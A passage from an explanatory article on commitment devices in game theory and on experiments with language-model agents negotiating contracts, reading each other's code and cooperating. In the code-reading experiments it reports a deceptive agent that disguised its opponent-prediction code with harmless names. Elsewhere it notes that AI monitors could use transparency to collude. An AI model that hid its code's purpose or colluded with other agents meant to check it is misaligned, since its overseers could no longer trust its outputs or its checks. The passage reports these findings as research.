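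Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. This is not obvious, because each seems to need a proof about the other's search before its own can succeed. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both searches would find it and both programs would cooperate, so P would be true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it within the length limit and cooperate.

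The same logic can work against cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other and get 1 point each, because mutual defection has a self-fulfilling proof. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets 0. Searching through so many proofs is impractical on a real computer, so the researchers used mathematics to work out what the programs would do, without running them.

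Programs can also simulate each other, but if each simply runs the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by adding a little randomness. Suppose a program cooperates immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise runs the other program on its own code and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which each program in the chain then copies. Against this program, one that always defects gets 1.1 points on average, compared with 2 for one that cooperates.

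With all these programs, the code a player shows must be the code that runs. If Column shows a cooperative program but secretly runs one that defects, Row's program will cooperate and Row will get 0. Row should submit a cooperative program only if it believes the chance of such a switch is below one half. Publishing code also lets a hostile reader look for weaknesses in it.

### Seeing only part of a program

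Most agents will have only partial information about each other. They might know which company trained the other agent's model, or how it behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Tests of an agent's behaviour therefore support cooperation only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real transaction.

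They also simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. Each program received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about which program it was facing. In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner. Every equilibrium was then mutual defection when signals about behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure could cooperate once the signals removed 14% of the uncertainty.

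These thresholds depend on the choice of the eight programs. Their sharpness also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency but no longer has a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation as a danger, since AI agents meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

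### When players have secrets

So far, both players have known all the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) is about players who have private information and may not want to reveal it. In its main example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know how strong the second is.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The second country would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so after the cost of war it expects 60 or 20. The first country thinks the two are equally likely. If it offers 60, the second country always accepts and the first keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak opponent accepts, leaving it with 80, while a strong one fights, leaving it with an expected 20. That averages 50, which is more than 40, so the first country offers 20 and risks a war that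 neither side would want if both knew how strong the second country was.

The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If a sneak attack there would reduce its payoff by 30, a peaceful split that gave it 65 would leave it with only 35, less than the 60 it would get from war. It therefore keeps its secret and fights. With the right kind of commitment, it could admit inspectors on the condition that the first country had bound itself to offer 65 to a strong opponent and not to attack. The strong country would then get 65 and the first country 35, compared with 60 and 20 from war.

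Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. Players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could expect while the others punished it. If a player refuses the agreed commitment, the others share their information among themselves but not with that player. Without verified disclosure, an agreement must ensure that no player gains by lying about its private information, which rules out some efficient outcomes. Verification removes this constraint, but Di Giovanni and Clifton say current systems cannot disclose and commit in this way.

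Schlegel and Sun consider a different safeguard, letting an agent commit to forgetting what it has learned. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An agent running in secure hardware could inspect the information and be certain to forget it if it did not buy.

### Agents that write their own contracts

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts between language-model agents in a board game. Two agents cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of that colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. Agents may promise to supply chips for a partner's later moves, but the basic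 game doesn't force them to keep these promises. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, usually once per board.

Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In other conditions, the agents negotiated a contract before the first move. In the formal version, another language model acted as judge and turned the agreed terms into a list of who would pay for which squares. Once both agents had approved the list, software made the payments, and an agent that could not pay lost all its points. In the natural-language version, the negotiation served as the contract, and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.

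On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a formal contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed help with four, so they had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with formal contracts, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language ones. Agents that turned down a deal also cited their contract as the reason more often when it was in natural language (94% against 74%). Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have overestimated how much they had already agreed on, perhaps because gaps are harder to see in a long conversation than in a list of squares.

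Formal terms can also save effort when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two agents with the same goal but different private information worked together in Minecraft. Small models trained to send proposals in a compact formal language succeeded as often as those using free-form messages, and their median time to commitment was 68% shorter. The researchers checked separately whether agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the task, since agents can faithfully carry out the wrong plan.

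On half of the boards in the study by Wyse and colleagues, the red agent could reach the goal alone but the blue agent could not. Formal contracts raised the blue agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the red agent's. Each chip is worth 5 points, so the red agent gains nothing from trading chips one for one. It benefits only if it receives more than it gives, but in 49% of these contracts each agent supplied chips for the same number of squares. When the agents could instead promise each other a share of the points for finishing, the terms were often very unequal, and in 39% of cases on these boards only one agent would receive anything. The experiment used older models and single encounters between copies of the same model, so it is weak evidence about how current agents would bargain with strangers.

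### Agents that read each other's code

Cooperation between readable programs depends on whether the agents reading them understand the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and still 84% after the experimenters replaced almost every name in the code with meaningless text. Some weaker models were right less than half the time when they had to answer immediately, but most of these were right at least 70% of the time when they could reason first.

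These strategies were not written to fool a reader, and the partner in the question never changed its behaviour. Program equilibrium is harder for a reader because each program's move depends on the other's. An opponent that could choose its own code could also look for programs that the reader gets wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and the programs played ten rounds of a game in each stage. The agents could see the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and their programs could read the opponent's current code during play. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

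Readable code can still mislead. In a game where players had to collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent privately planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a simple-looking decoy function. The program it submitted left out the decoy but gave the prediction code harmless-looking names. A careful reader could have worked out what the program did.

These matches are only partly a test of program equilibrium. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents moved towards simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. Cooperation could therefore have come from repeated play rather than from reading code.

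A smaller experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's idea. Pairs of agents running DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, and the programs then played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, so cooperation did not require identical text. But the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from recognising similar code. The prompt also suggested counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appeared in the opponent's program, a method that a dishonest opponent could easily exploit.

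Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, represent agents' policies as programs because neural networks cannot interpret each other's weights. A language model writes each agent's program and revises it in response to the other agent's, using the game's payoffs and software tests as feedback. The researchers report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Agents' interests mostly align in such games. In a one-shot dilemma, by contrast, the best response to a program that always cooperates is one that always defects, so this method would lead to cooperation only if the agents began with suitable conditional programs.

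### Where the trust goes

Agents that can bind themselves still need trust, but instead of trusting Column, Row has to trust the enforcer, the mediator or whoever runs the programs. The thresholds of two thirds and one half measure how much of this trust Row needs. In the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, agents relied on a language model to write down or interpret their terms, and that model was also one of the six that played the game.

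Secure hardware can reduce how much players must trust a computer's operator. Schlegel and Sun describe processors that run a program in a sealed environment and produce cryptographic evidence of which program is running. On recent Nvidia chips, this slows a language model by no more than about 7%. Users must still trust the chip's design, and researchers have extracted secrets from such systems by observing their timing and patterns of memory use. Because the evidence only identifies the program, someone must still work out what the program will do, which the coin-collecting agent planned to make difficult.

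Moving trust to a third party is worthwhile when the third party is easier to check than the partner. A marketplace that enforces a million contracts has a public record and a business to lose, while a new agent may have neither. But the marketplace is also a much more attractive target for bribery or attack, and one failure could affect every contract it enforces.

Contracts also leave agents relying on each other for whatever the terms don't cover. Wyse and colleagues' agents typically signed contracts for fewer squares than they needed, and had to depend on promises that either agent could break for the remaining squares.

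## Binding commitments made in small steps

A contract that takes effect only when both players sign gives neither a way to harm the other. Letting a player bind itself without the other's agreement is more dangerous, because a large enough promise can change what the other player will do.

### A pledge that never comes due

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the danger with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

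| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest when Row swerves and Column goes straight. Suppose that before they play, Row binds itself to pay Column 20 points if that happens. The payoffs for that outcome become −19 for Row and 22 for Column. Row now does better by going straight whatever Column does (2 against 0, or −10 against −19), so Column does best to swerve. Row gets 2 instead of 1, Column gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Row never pays the 20 points, because the pledge gives Row a reason to avoid the outcome that would trigger the payment. Any pledge above 11 points would have the same effect.

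Jackson and Wilkie established the general problem with a model in which all players promise side payments of any size at the same time, in a single round. They found that in some games every equilibrium with side payments is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

Large pledges can also let one player take advantage of another that needs compensation. In the next game from Geffner and colleagues, A is Column's dominant action, and the only equilibrium is for both to play A.

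| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If both played B, they would have 7 points between them, and Row could compensate Column for its loss of 3. But Row can get Column to play B for fewer points by making two pledges at once. It promises Column 2.1 points if Row plays A and Column plays B, and 1.1 points if both play B. Column then gets slightly more from B than from A whatever Row does: 0.1 instead of 0 if Row plays A, and −1.9 instead of −2 if Row plays B. Both therefore play B, and Row ends up with 8.9 and Column with −1.9, which is worse for Column than if pledges had been impossible.

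### Six pledges of one point

Geffner and colleagues' solution is a form of staged commitment that limits how much players can pledge at a time.

1. Each player decides how much it will pay in each possible outcome of the game. It can promise the points to another player or promise to burn them, so that nobody gets them. What it adds for any one outcome in a round cannot exceed a fixed cap.
2. The pledges become public and binding, and the payoffs change accordingly.
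3. The players vote on whether to hold another round of pledges. They continue only if everyone agrees.
4. Once anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the pledges made so far in force.

Suppose the cap is 1 point in the game above. The players plan that in each of six rounds, Row will pledge to pay Column 1 more point if both play B. After the sixth round, they will stop and play B.

| Pledges so far | Payoffs if both play B |
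|---|---|
| 0 | 10, −3 |
| 1 | 9, −2 |
| 2 | 8, −1 |
| 3 | 7, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 2 |
| 6 | 4, 3 |

If either player departs from the plan, the other votes to stop and both play A, which gives them 0 each. This threat is credible because A remains the best reply to A. A player that switches alone from A to B loses 2 points, and in one round Row can offset at most 1 point of Column's loss by pledging to pay it for switching. Row can also pledge to burn 1 point if both play A, but it would still get −1 from A and −2 from switching. The same limits apply to Column. Mutual A therefore remains an equilibrium whatever a single player does in one round, so it can serve as a punishment that leaves the deviating player with 0 points or less. Row's earlier manoeuvre required a pledge of more than 2 points for one outcome. With a cap of 1 point per round, that would take three rounds, and Column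 would stop after the first.

The threat also explains why Row makes the last two pledges. After four, both players would already gain by playing B, and Row would rather stop there with 6 points than finish with 4. But if Row stops, the plan is for both to play A. This punishment is a Nash equilibrium, but it hurts both players, who could agree to ignore the plan and take 6 and 1 instead. If Row expects Column to give in, it will stop after the fourth pledge. Partners who start small face a similar temptation to abandon their schedule once it has served its purpose.

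Even after all six pledges, mutual A is still an equilibrium, so the players have to trust each other to play B. They don't need much confidence, though. B is better for Row if Column plays it with probability above 1/4, and for Column if Row plays it with probability above 2/7.

Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler rule that lets any player cancel all the pledges before play begins, so Row could pledge all 6 points at once. They think this rule is unrealistic because it lets players void one another's binding contracts. But a marketplace that enforces only jointly signed contracts offers much the same protection. The staged protocol is most useful where an agent can bind itself without anyone's consent, for example by setting up an automatic payment that it cannot cancel.

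### The theorem and its exceptions

The main theorem covers any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium (defined below). If a division of the game's highest total payoff gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, then for some cap the staged protocol has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. In the example, this covers any split of the 7 points that gives both players something.

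An equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is non-degenerate if every player would strictly lose by switching alone. If players do randomize, non-degeneracy also requires that small changes in the payoffs shift their probabilities only slightly. Most equilibria are non-degenerate, but Geffner and colleagues give an example of one that isn't.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
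| **Row plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Mutual A is an equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual C. When both play A, either can switch to B without losing points, so if Row pledges to burn a tiny amount when both play A, B becomes Row's dominant action. Column's best reply is also B, which gives Row 9 points and Column only 2. Column could try to prevent this by promising to make up Row's loss, but Row can defeat that with another tiny pledge, to pay Column a little when Row plays A and Column plays B. No cap on pledges is low enough to stop Row. If mutual A gave each player 5.5 points instead of 5, a cap below 0.25 would protect it as a threat.

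Geffner and colleagues show that players who cannot pay each other can still use burning alone to reach any outcome that gives all of them strictly more than the original equilibrium. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, each player could pledge in every round to burn another tenth of a point if it defects while the other cooperates. After fifteen rounds of pledges, a lone defector would get 1.5 points instead of 3, as in the arbitrator's game. The players in effect set up the fine themselves, and neither burns anything if both cooperate.

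The number of rounds needed rises as the cap falls, and also depends on the number of players, the size of the payoffs and the number of actions. Geffner and colleagues do not give a practical formula for the cap, and say that a cap derived from their proof would usually be much lower than necessary. Thousands of rounds would be tedious for people but might not be a problem for software.

### Giving up actions in turn

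Players can also bind themselves by giving up options instead of promising payments. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) study two players who take turns removing their own available actions. When one declines to remove any more, they play the game that remains. The name comes from arms reduction, where a country that gives up too many weapons at once would be exposed to attack. Two companies that could sue each other over patents might use a similar series of legal agreements.

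The paper's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third, harmful action.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row harms** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defection is dominant, so without disarmament each player gets 1 point. If Row gives up defection first and Column keeps it and defects, Row's best reply is to harm, and both get half a point. Column therefore does better to give up defection too. Cooperating then beats harming whatever the other player does, and both get 3 points. Row can safely go first because it can still punish defection by harming. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would be left with only cooperation, and Column would defect and get 4 points.

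Checking whether a given disarmament schedule works is easy. At each step, the player whose turn it is must not be able to guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end. Finding a schedule is much harder. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any schedule leads to a particular outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem is NP-complete even when schedules are limited to three steps, but it is easy when they are limited to two.

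Players can reach more outcomes if they can limit how often they will use an action rather than giving it up entirely. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always gains a player 1 point and lowers the other's payoff by 3. If Row defects with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Column therefore expects 3 + *q* − 3*p* points. Suppose Row binds itself to defect at most half the time. If Column then stops making commitments and always defects, it gets 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would get from full cooperation. Column should therefore match the limit and let the process continue. But if Row had gone straight to a limit of one quarter, Column could have stopped there, always defected and got 3.25. To be safe, Row's first step must leave it free to defect at least a third of the time.

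These steps fail if the players know which one will be the last. The player who has to take the last step gains nothing by it and so won't take it. The step before then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier step, just as it rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Deng and Conitzer solve this by deciding at random after every step whether disarmament ends there. If the chance of ending is 10%, the players are willing to continue as long as no step cuts a player's limit below 37% of its previous level.

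The six-pledge plan doesn't need a coin toss even though everyone knows which pledge is the last. If Row withholds the sixth pledge, the players can punish it by playing A, which is still an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that refuses the last disarmament step faces no such punishment, because both players will defect as often as their limits allow whether or not it refuses.

Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for this kind of partial disarmament. If some way of playing the game gives both players more than each can guarantee itself, they can reach payoffs at least that high without repeating the game. The theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, so the disarmament schedule may rely on threats a player would not want to carry out.

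Promising not to defect more than half the time is also an odd kind of commitment. Deng and Conitzer suggest that the probability can instead stand for a quantity, such as the share of its resources that a player devotes to an action. Their second paper, *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018), develops this idea. Suppose Row and Column each have two weapons. Using the first gains its owner 1 point and takes 2 from the other side. Using the second also takes 2 from the other side but gains its owner nothing. If neither side disarms, both use the first weapon and end up with −1. They can each get 0 instead if Row scraps its first weapon, Column then scraps both of its own, and Row finally scraps its second. If Column refuses to disarm, Row can use its remaining weapon, which leaves Column with −1 at best. This threat is credible because using the weapon doesn't lower Row's own score.

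If each side has only the first weapon, neither will scrap it completely, because the other would then keep its own. They can still disarm if the weapon is divisible, for example by each repeatedly scrapping half of what it has left. After Row's first cut, Column would get 0 by stopping and using its full stock, no more than it would get from complete disarmament. Somewhat smaller cuts would make continuing better for Column than stopping. The sides come closer and closer to 0 points each, and again need a coin toss to hide which step is the last.

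Deng and Conitzer extend their folk theorem for divisible resources to any number of players and give a version for subgame perfect equilibrium. Finding a schedule is still NP-complete when players must scrap whole weapons. The model also assumes that each side sees exactly what the other has scrapped and that nobody can rearm. Software agents may struggle to meet those conditions, since they would have to show that they had kept no copy of what they gave up.

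### Promises that others can check

An observer can check afterwards whether a player kept all the promises in these protocols. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) suggest that this is close to necessary for an outsider to enforce a promise, whether through the courts or through damage to the player's reputation. A promise about how an agent will make its decisions is harder to enforce because checking it requires insight into the agent's reasoning.

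Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such promises to find safe Pareto improvements, agreements that leave nobody worse off no matter how the players would have played without them. This avoids having to predict which equilibrium the players would have reached. In the main example, two countries dispute a stretch of sea that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They could also claim the waters on either side, which already belong to one country or the other, but without an agreement this is a dominated choice.

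Under the agreement, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They then take the real actions the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices. The first country's payoff is listed first.

| Choices | Without agreement | With agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
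| First chooses announcement, second navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The improvement is possible because controlling the whole seaway is worth 8 to the country that gets it and −1 to the other. In the second row, a random draw gives the whole seaway to the first country with probability 2/3 and otherwise to the second, for average payoffs of 5 and 2. If both choose navy, an even chance of war or joint control gives each an average of −4. The published example has −5.5 here, but the argument requires −4 because every new payoff must be 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The countries then face the same game on a different scale, so they have no reason to choose differently. Whatever they would have done, the agreement makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. A public source of random numbers would let observers check that the countries followed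 the draw.

This relies on players treating rescaled versions of a game alike, which language-model agents may not do. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunts, changing the prompt had large effects even though the payoffs stayed the same. Such agreements are relatively easy to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly determine whether one exists when its outcomes can be random draws. However, determining whether players can achieve a safe improvement by giving up actions is NP-complete.

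### Where small steps don't help

The cap in the staged protocol limits how fast a player can change the game, but not how much it can end up owing. After six pledges, Row owes Column 6 points if both play B. If Row fails to pay, Column is left with −3. If Column believes the payment will arrive with probability *e*, mutual B is worth 6*e* − 3 to it, so it should accept the plan only if *e* is above one half. Small steps don't reduce this risk, because the whole payment falls due at the end, whereas in a relationship that starts small, each partner delivers something before the stakes rise. Requiring Row to deposit 1 point with the enforcer in each round would protect Column if Row refused to pay, but not if the enforcer were dishonest.

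The players also have to know one another's payoffs. Suppose they intend to share the gain equally, which would give each 3.5 points. If only Row knows that mutual B is worth 10 points to it, Row could claim that the figure is 7. The total gain would then appear to be 4 points, so Column would accept a pledge of 5, and Row would gain 5 points to Column's 2. But if Column is suspicious and insists on a pledge of 6.5, an honest Row to whom mutual B is worth only 6 would have to refuse, and they would lose a joint gain of 3. Geffner and colleagues' proofs rely on full knowledge of the payoffs and leave the case of private information open.

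Even with known payoffs, the players have to agree on a split. In the example, any number of pledges from four to nine leaves both better off, but refusing to make any pledges is also an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues suggest using a default, such as equal shares, without an explicit agreement. They expect few problems in practice, citing evidence that rational players with aligned incentives tend to avoid inefficient outcomes. GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes and the unequal contracts between agents in Wyse and colleagues' study give less reason for confidence.

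### Osgood's unilateral concessions

Hostile states often have nobody to enforce their promises. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that they might instead limit their weapons informally, with each side continuing its restraint only as long as the other matched it. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more forgiving approach called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a small concession and invites the other to respond. Heinrich explains in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* that the first concessions do not depend on a response. Each must be small enough to leave the country's defences intact.

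Announcing concessions in advance makes them harder to misread. Continuing to make them even if the other side does not respond immediately also helps to avoid the cycles of retaliation that tit-for-tat can produce.

In the best-known historical case, the "Kennedy experiment" of 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded by announcing that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, another advocate of gradual concessions, saw these events as support for the approach. But Kennedy's offer was conditional from the start, contrary to Osgood's advice, and Etzioni himself acknowledged that each side gave up little. The United States had already carried out twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and had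 enough data to analyse for at least a year, while the Soviet Union was probably planning to phase out the bombers anyway.

In the early 1990s, the United States announced that it would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. It also stopped routinely carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet Union responded with similar measures, including eliminating nuclear artillery shells and mines. Critics again argued that both governments had only publicised what they would have done anyway. Heinrich nevertheless thinks the measures improved security, partly because moving the weapons to central sites made them easier to control and harder to steal.

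These cases show that rivals sometimes reciprocate concessions, but not that the concessions caused the change. Etzioni thought that even symbolic opening concessions could work, while Osgood wanted steps that affected the other side's security. The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson has argued that concessions are more convincing when they involve a greater sacrifice, for much the same reason that cooperation in a first game with tiny stakes reveals little about a partner.

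Daniel Druckman, a researcher on negotiation, doubted that distrustful rivals could find a suitable first step. A concession may be too small to draw a response or so large that the country offering it becomes vulnerable. He thought reciprocal concessions more often resulted from improving relations than caused them.

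## Which mechanisms language-model agents can use

Most experiments on cooperation between language-model agents test one mechanism at a time, each with its own models, payoffs and prompts. Their results therefore can't show whether agents would do better with contracts than with, say, records of one another's behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark, CoopEval, that makes this comparison by having the same six models play the same games and changing only the mechanism.

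### Six models and four dilemmas

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without reasoning. They instructed every agent to maximise its own points. They left the names of the games out of the prompts and called the actions A0, A1 and so on, to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised answers. They ran every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

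The agents played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which self-interest undermines cooperation.

- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to put 1 point into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it put in.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both would like to stay at 5, but a seller that drops to 4 gets 6, and the same incentive to undercut leads all the way down to 2.
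- In the trust game, an investor chooses whether to entrust more money to a partner, who at the same time chooses whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If the investor pays in and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor 0.

With the repetition and reputation mechanisms, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the results of the last three rounds. The simple version of reputation showed only a partner's own recent games, while the detailed version added higher-order information.

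With mediators and contracts, the agents had to design the mechanism themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would play for any number of delegating players, or a contract by attaching a payment to each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

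Each contract set the same payment for an action regardless of which player chose it. Payments cancelled out whenever all players chose the same action, so agents couldn't use these contracts to bargain over the gains from mutual cooperation. The contracts were therefore simpler than those in Wyse and colleagues' board game.

### Scores by game

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues score the payoff when everyone defects as 0 and the payoff when everyone cooperates as 1. The following table shows the published averages for each game, converted to this scale.

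| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

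The scores without a mechanism reflect the fact that the recent models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas. Even the more cooperative GPT-4o contributed in only about 20% of public goods games.

Contracts had the highest average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two scored almost the same, and in the trust game repetition beat both. The ranking of mediation and repetition is also uncertain, because their reported margins of error are 0.08 and 0.14. Reputation's weakness is clearer, because repetition beat both versions of it in all four games.

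Scores differed widely between models. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, which is possible because a player can collect payments from others that defect. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. This figure is very uncertain with so few repeats, but it shows that a contract can raise the group's total while leaving one signatory worse off.

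The researchers also tested a stag hunt, which they left out of the averages, and the ranking of the mechanisms was almost reversed. A successful hunt paid each agent 5 points. Agents averaged 3.67 points with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.89 with the detailed version of reputation, and 4.96 with the simple version. Reputation therefore worked very well where the only obstacle was doubt about the other player, but poorly where agents could gain by defecting. A designer relying only on the averages might choose contracts for a problem that a simple track record would solve.

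### The same guarantee, different results

The differences between mechanisms surprised Tewolde and colleagues because they had proved that all four can support cooperation. Their version of the folk theorem covers repetition, detailed reputation, mediation and contracts. With any of these, players can reach an outcome in subgame perfect equilibrium that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough probability that play continues.

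For each mechanism, the proof uses a plan similar to grim trigger. With contracts, for instance, everyone proposes the same contract, votes only for that one and signs it. If a different contract wins, they defect instead of signing it. Agents in the experiment had no way to agree on such a plan in advance, and the theorem doesn't show that they will find it. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

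The guarantees were also less equal in the experiment than in the theorem. Agents saw only three past rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when records have limited length. The experiment's continuation probability of 0.8 was still high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. The minimum is 5/8 in the trust game and 1/2 or lower in the other three games.

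The results more likely differ because some mechanisms require agents to predict more about one another than others do. Under a well-designed contract, an agent should cooperate whatever it expects the others to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating to a good mediator is never worse than defecting. When the game is repeated, an agent choosing between tit-for-tat and constant defection should choose tit-for-tat only if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that its partner will reciprocate. Under a reputation mechanism, an agent has to guess how a series of strangers will judge its record, and the strategy in the proof works only if they all apply the same rule about who is in good standing.

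Voting also lets weaker models benefit from a stronger model's proposal, because a group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. Repetition doesn't help weaker models in this way, because each agent must work out its own strategy. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81% of those proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

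Mediation still depended on each agent choosing to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

### Do agents need mechanisms that are easy to read?

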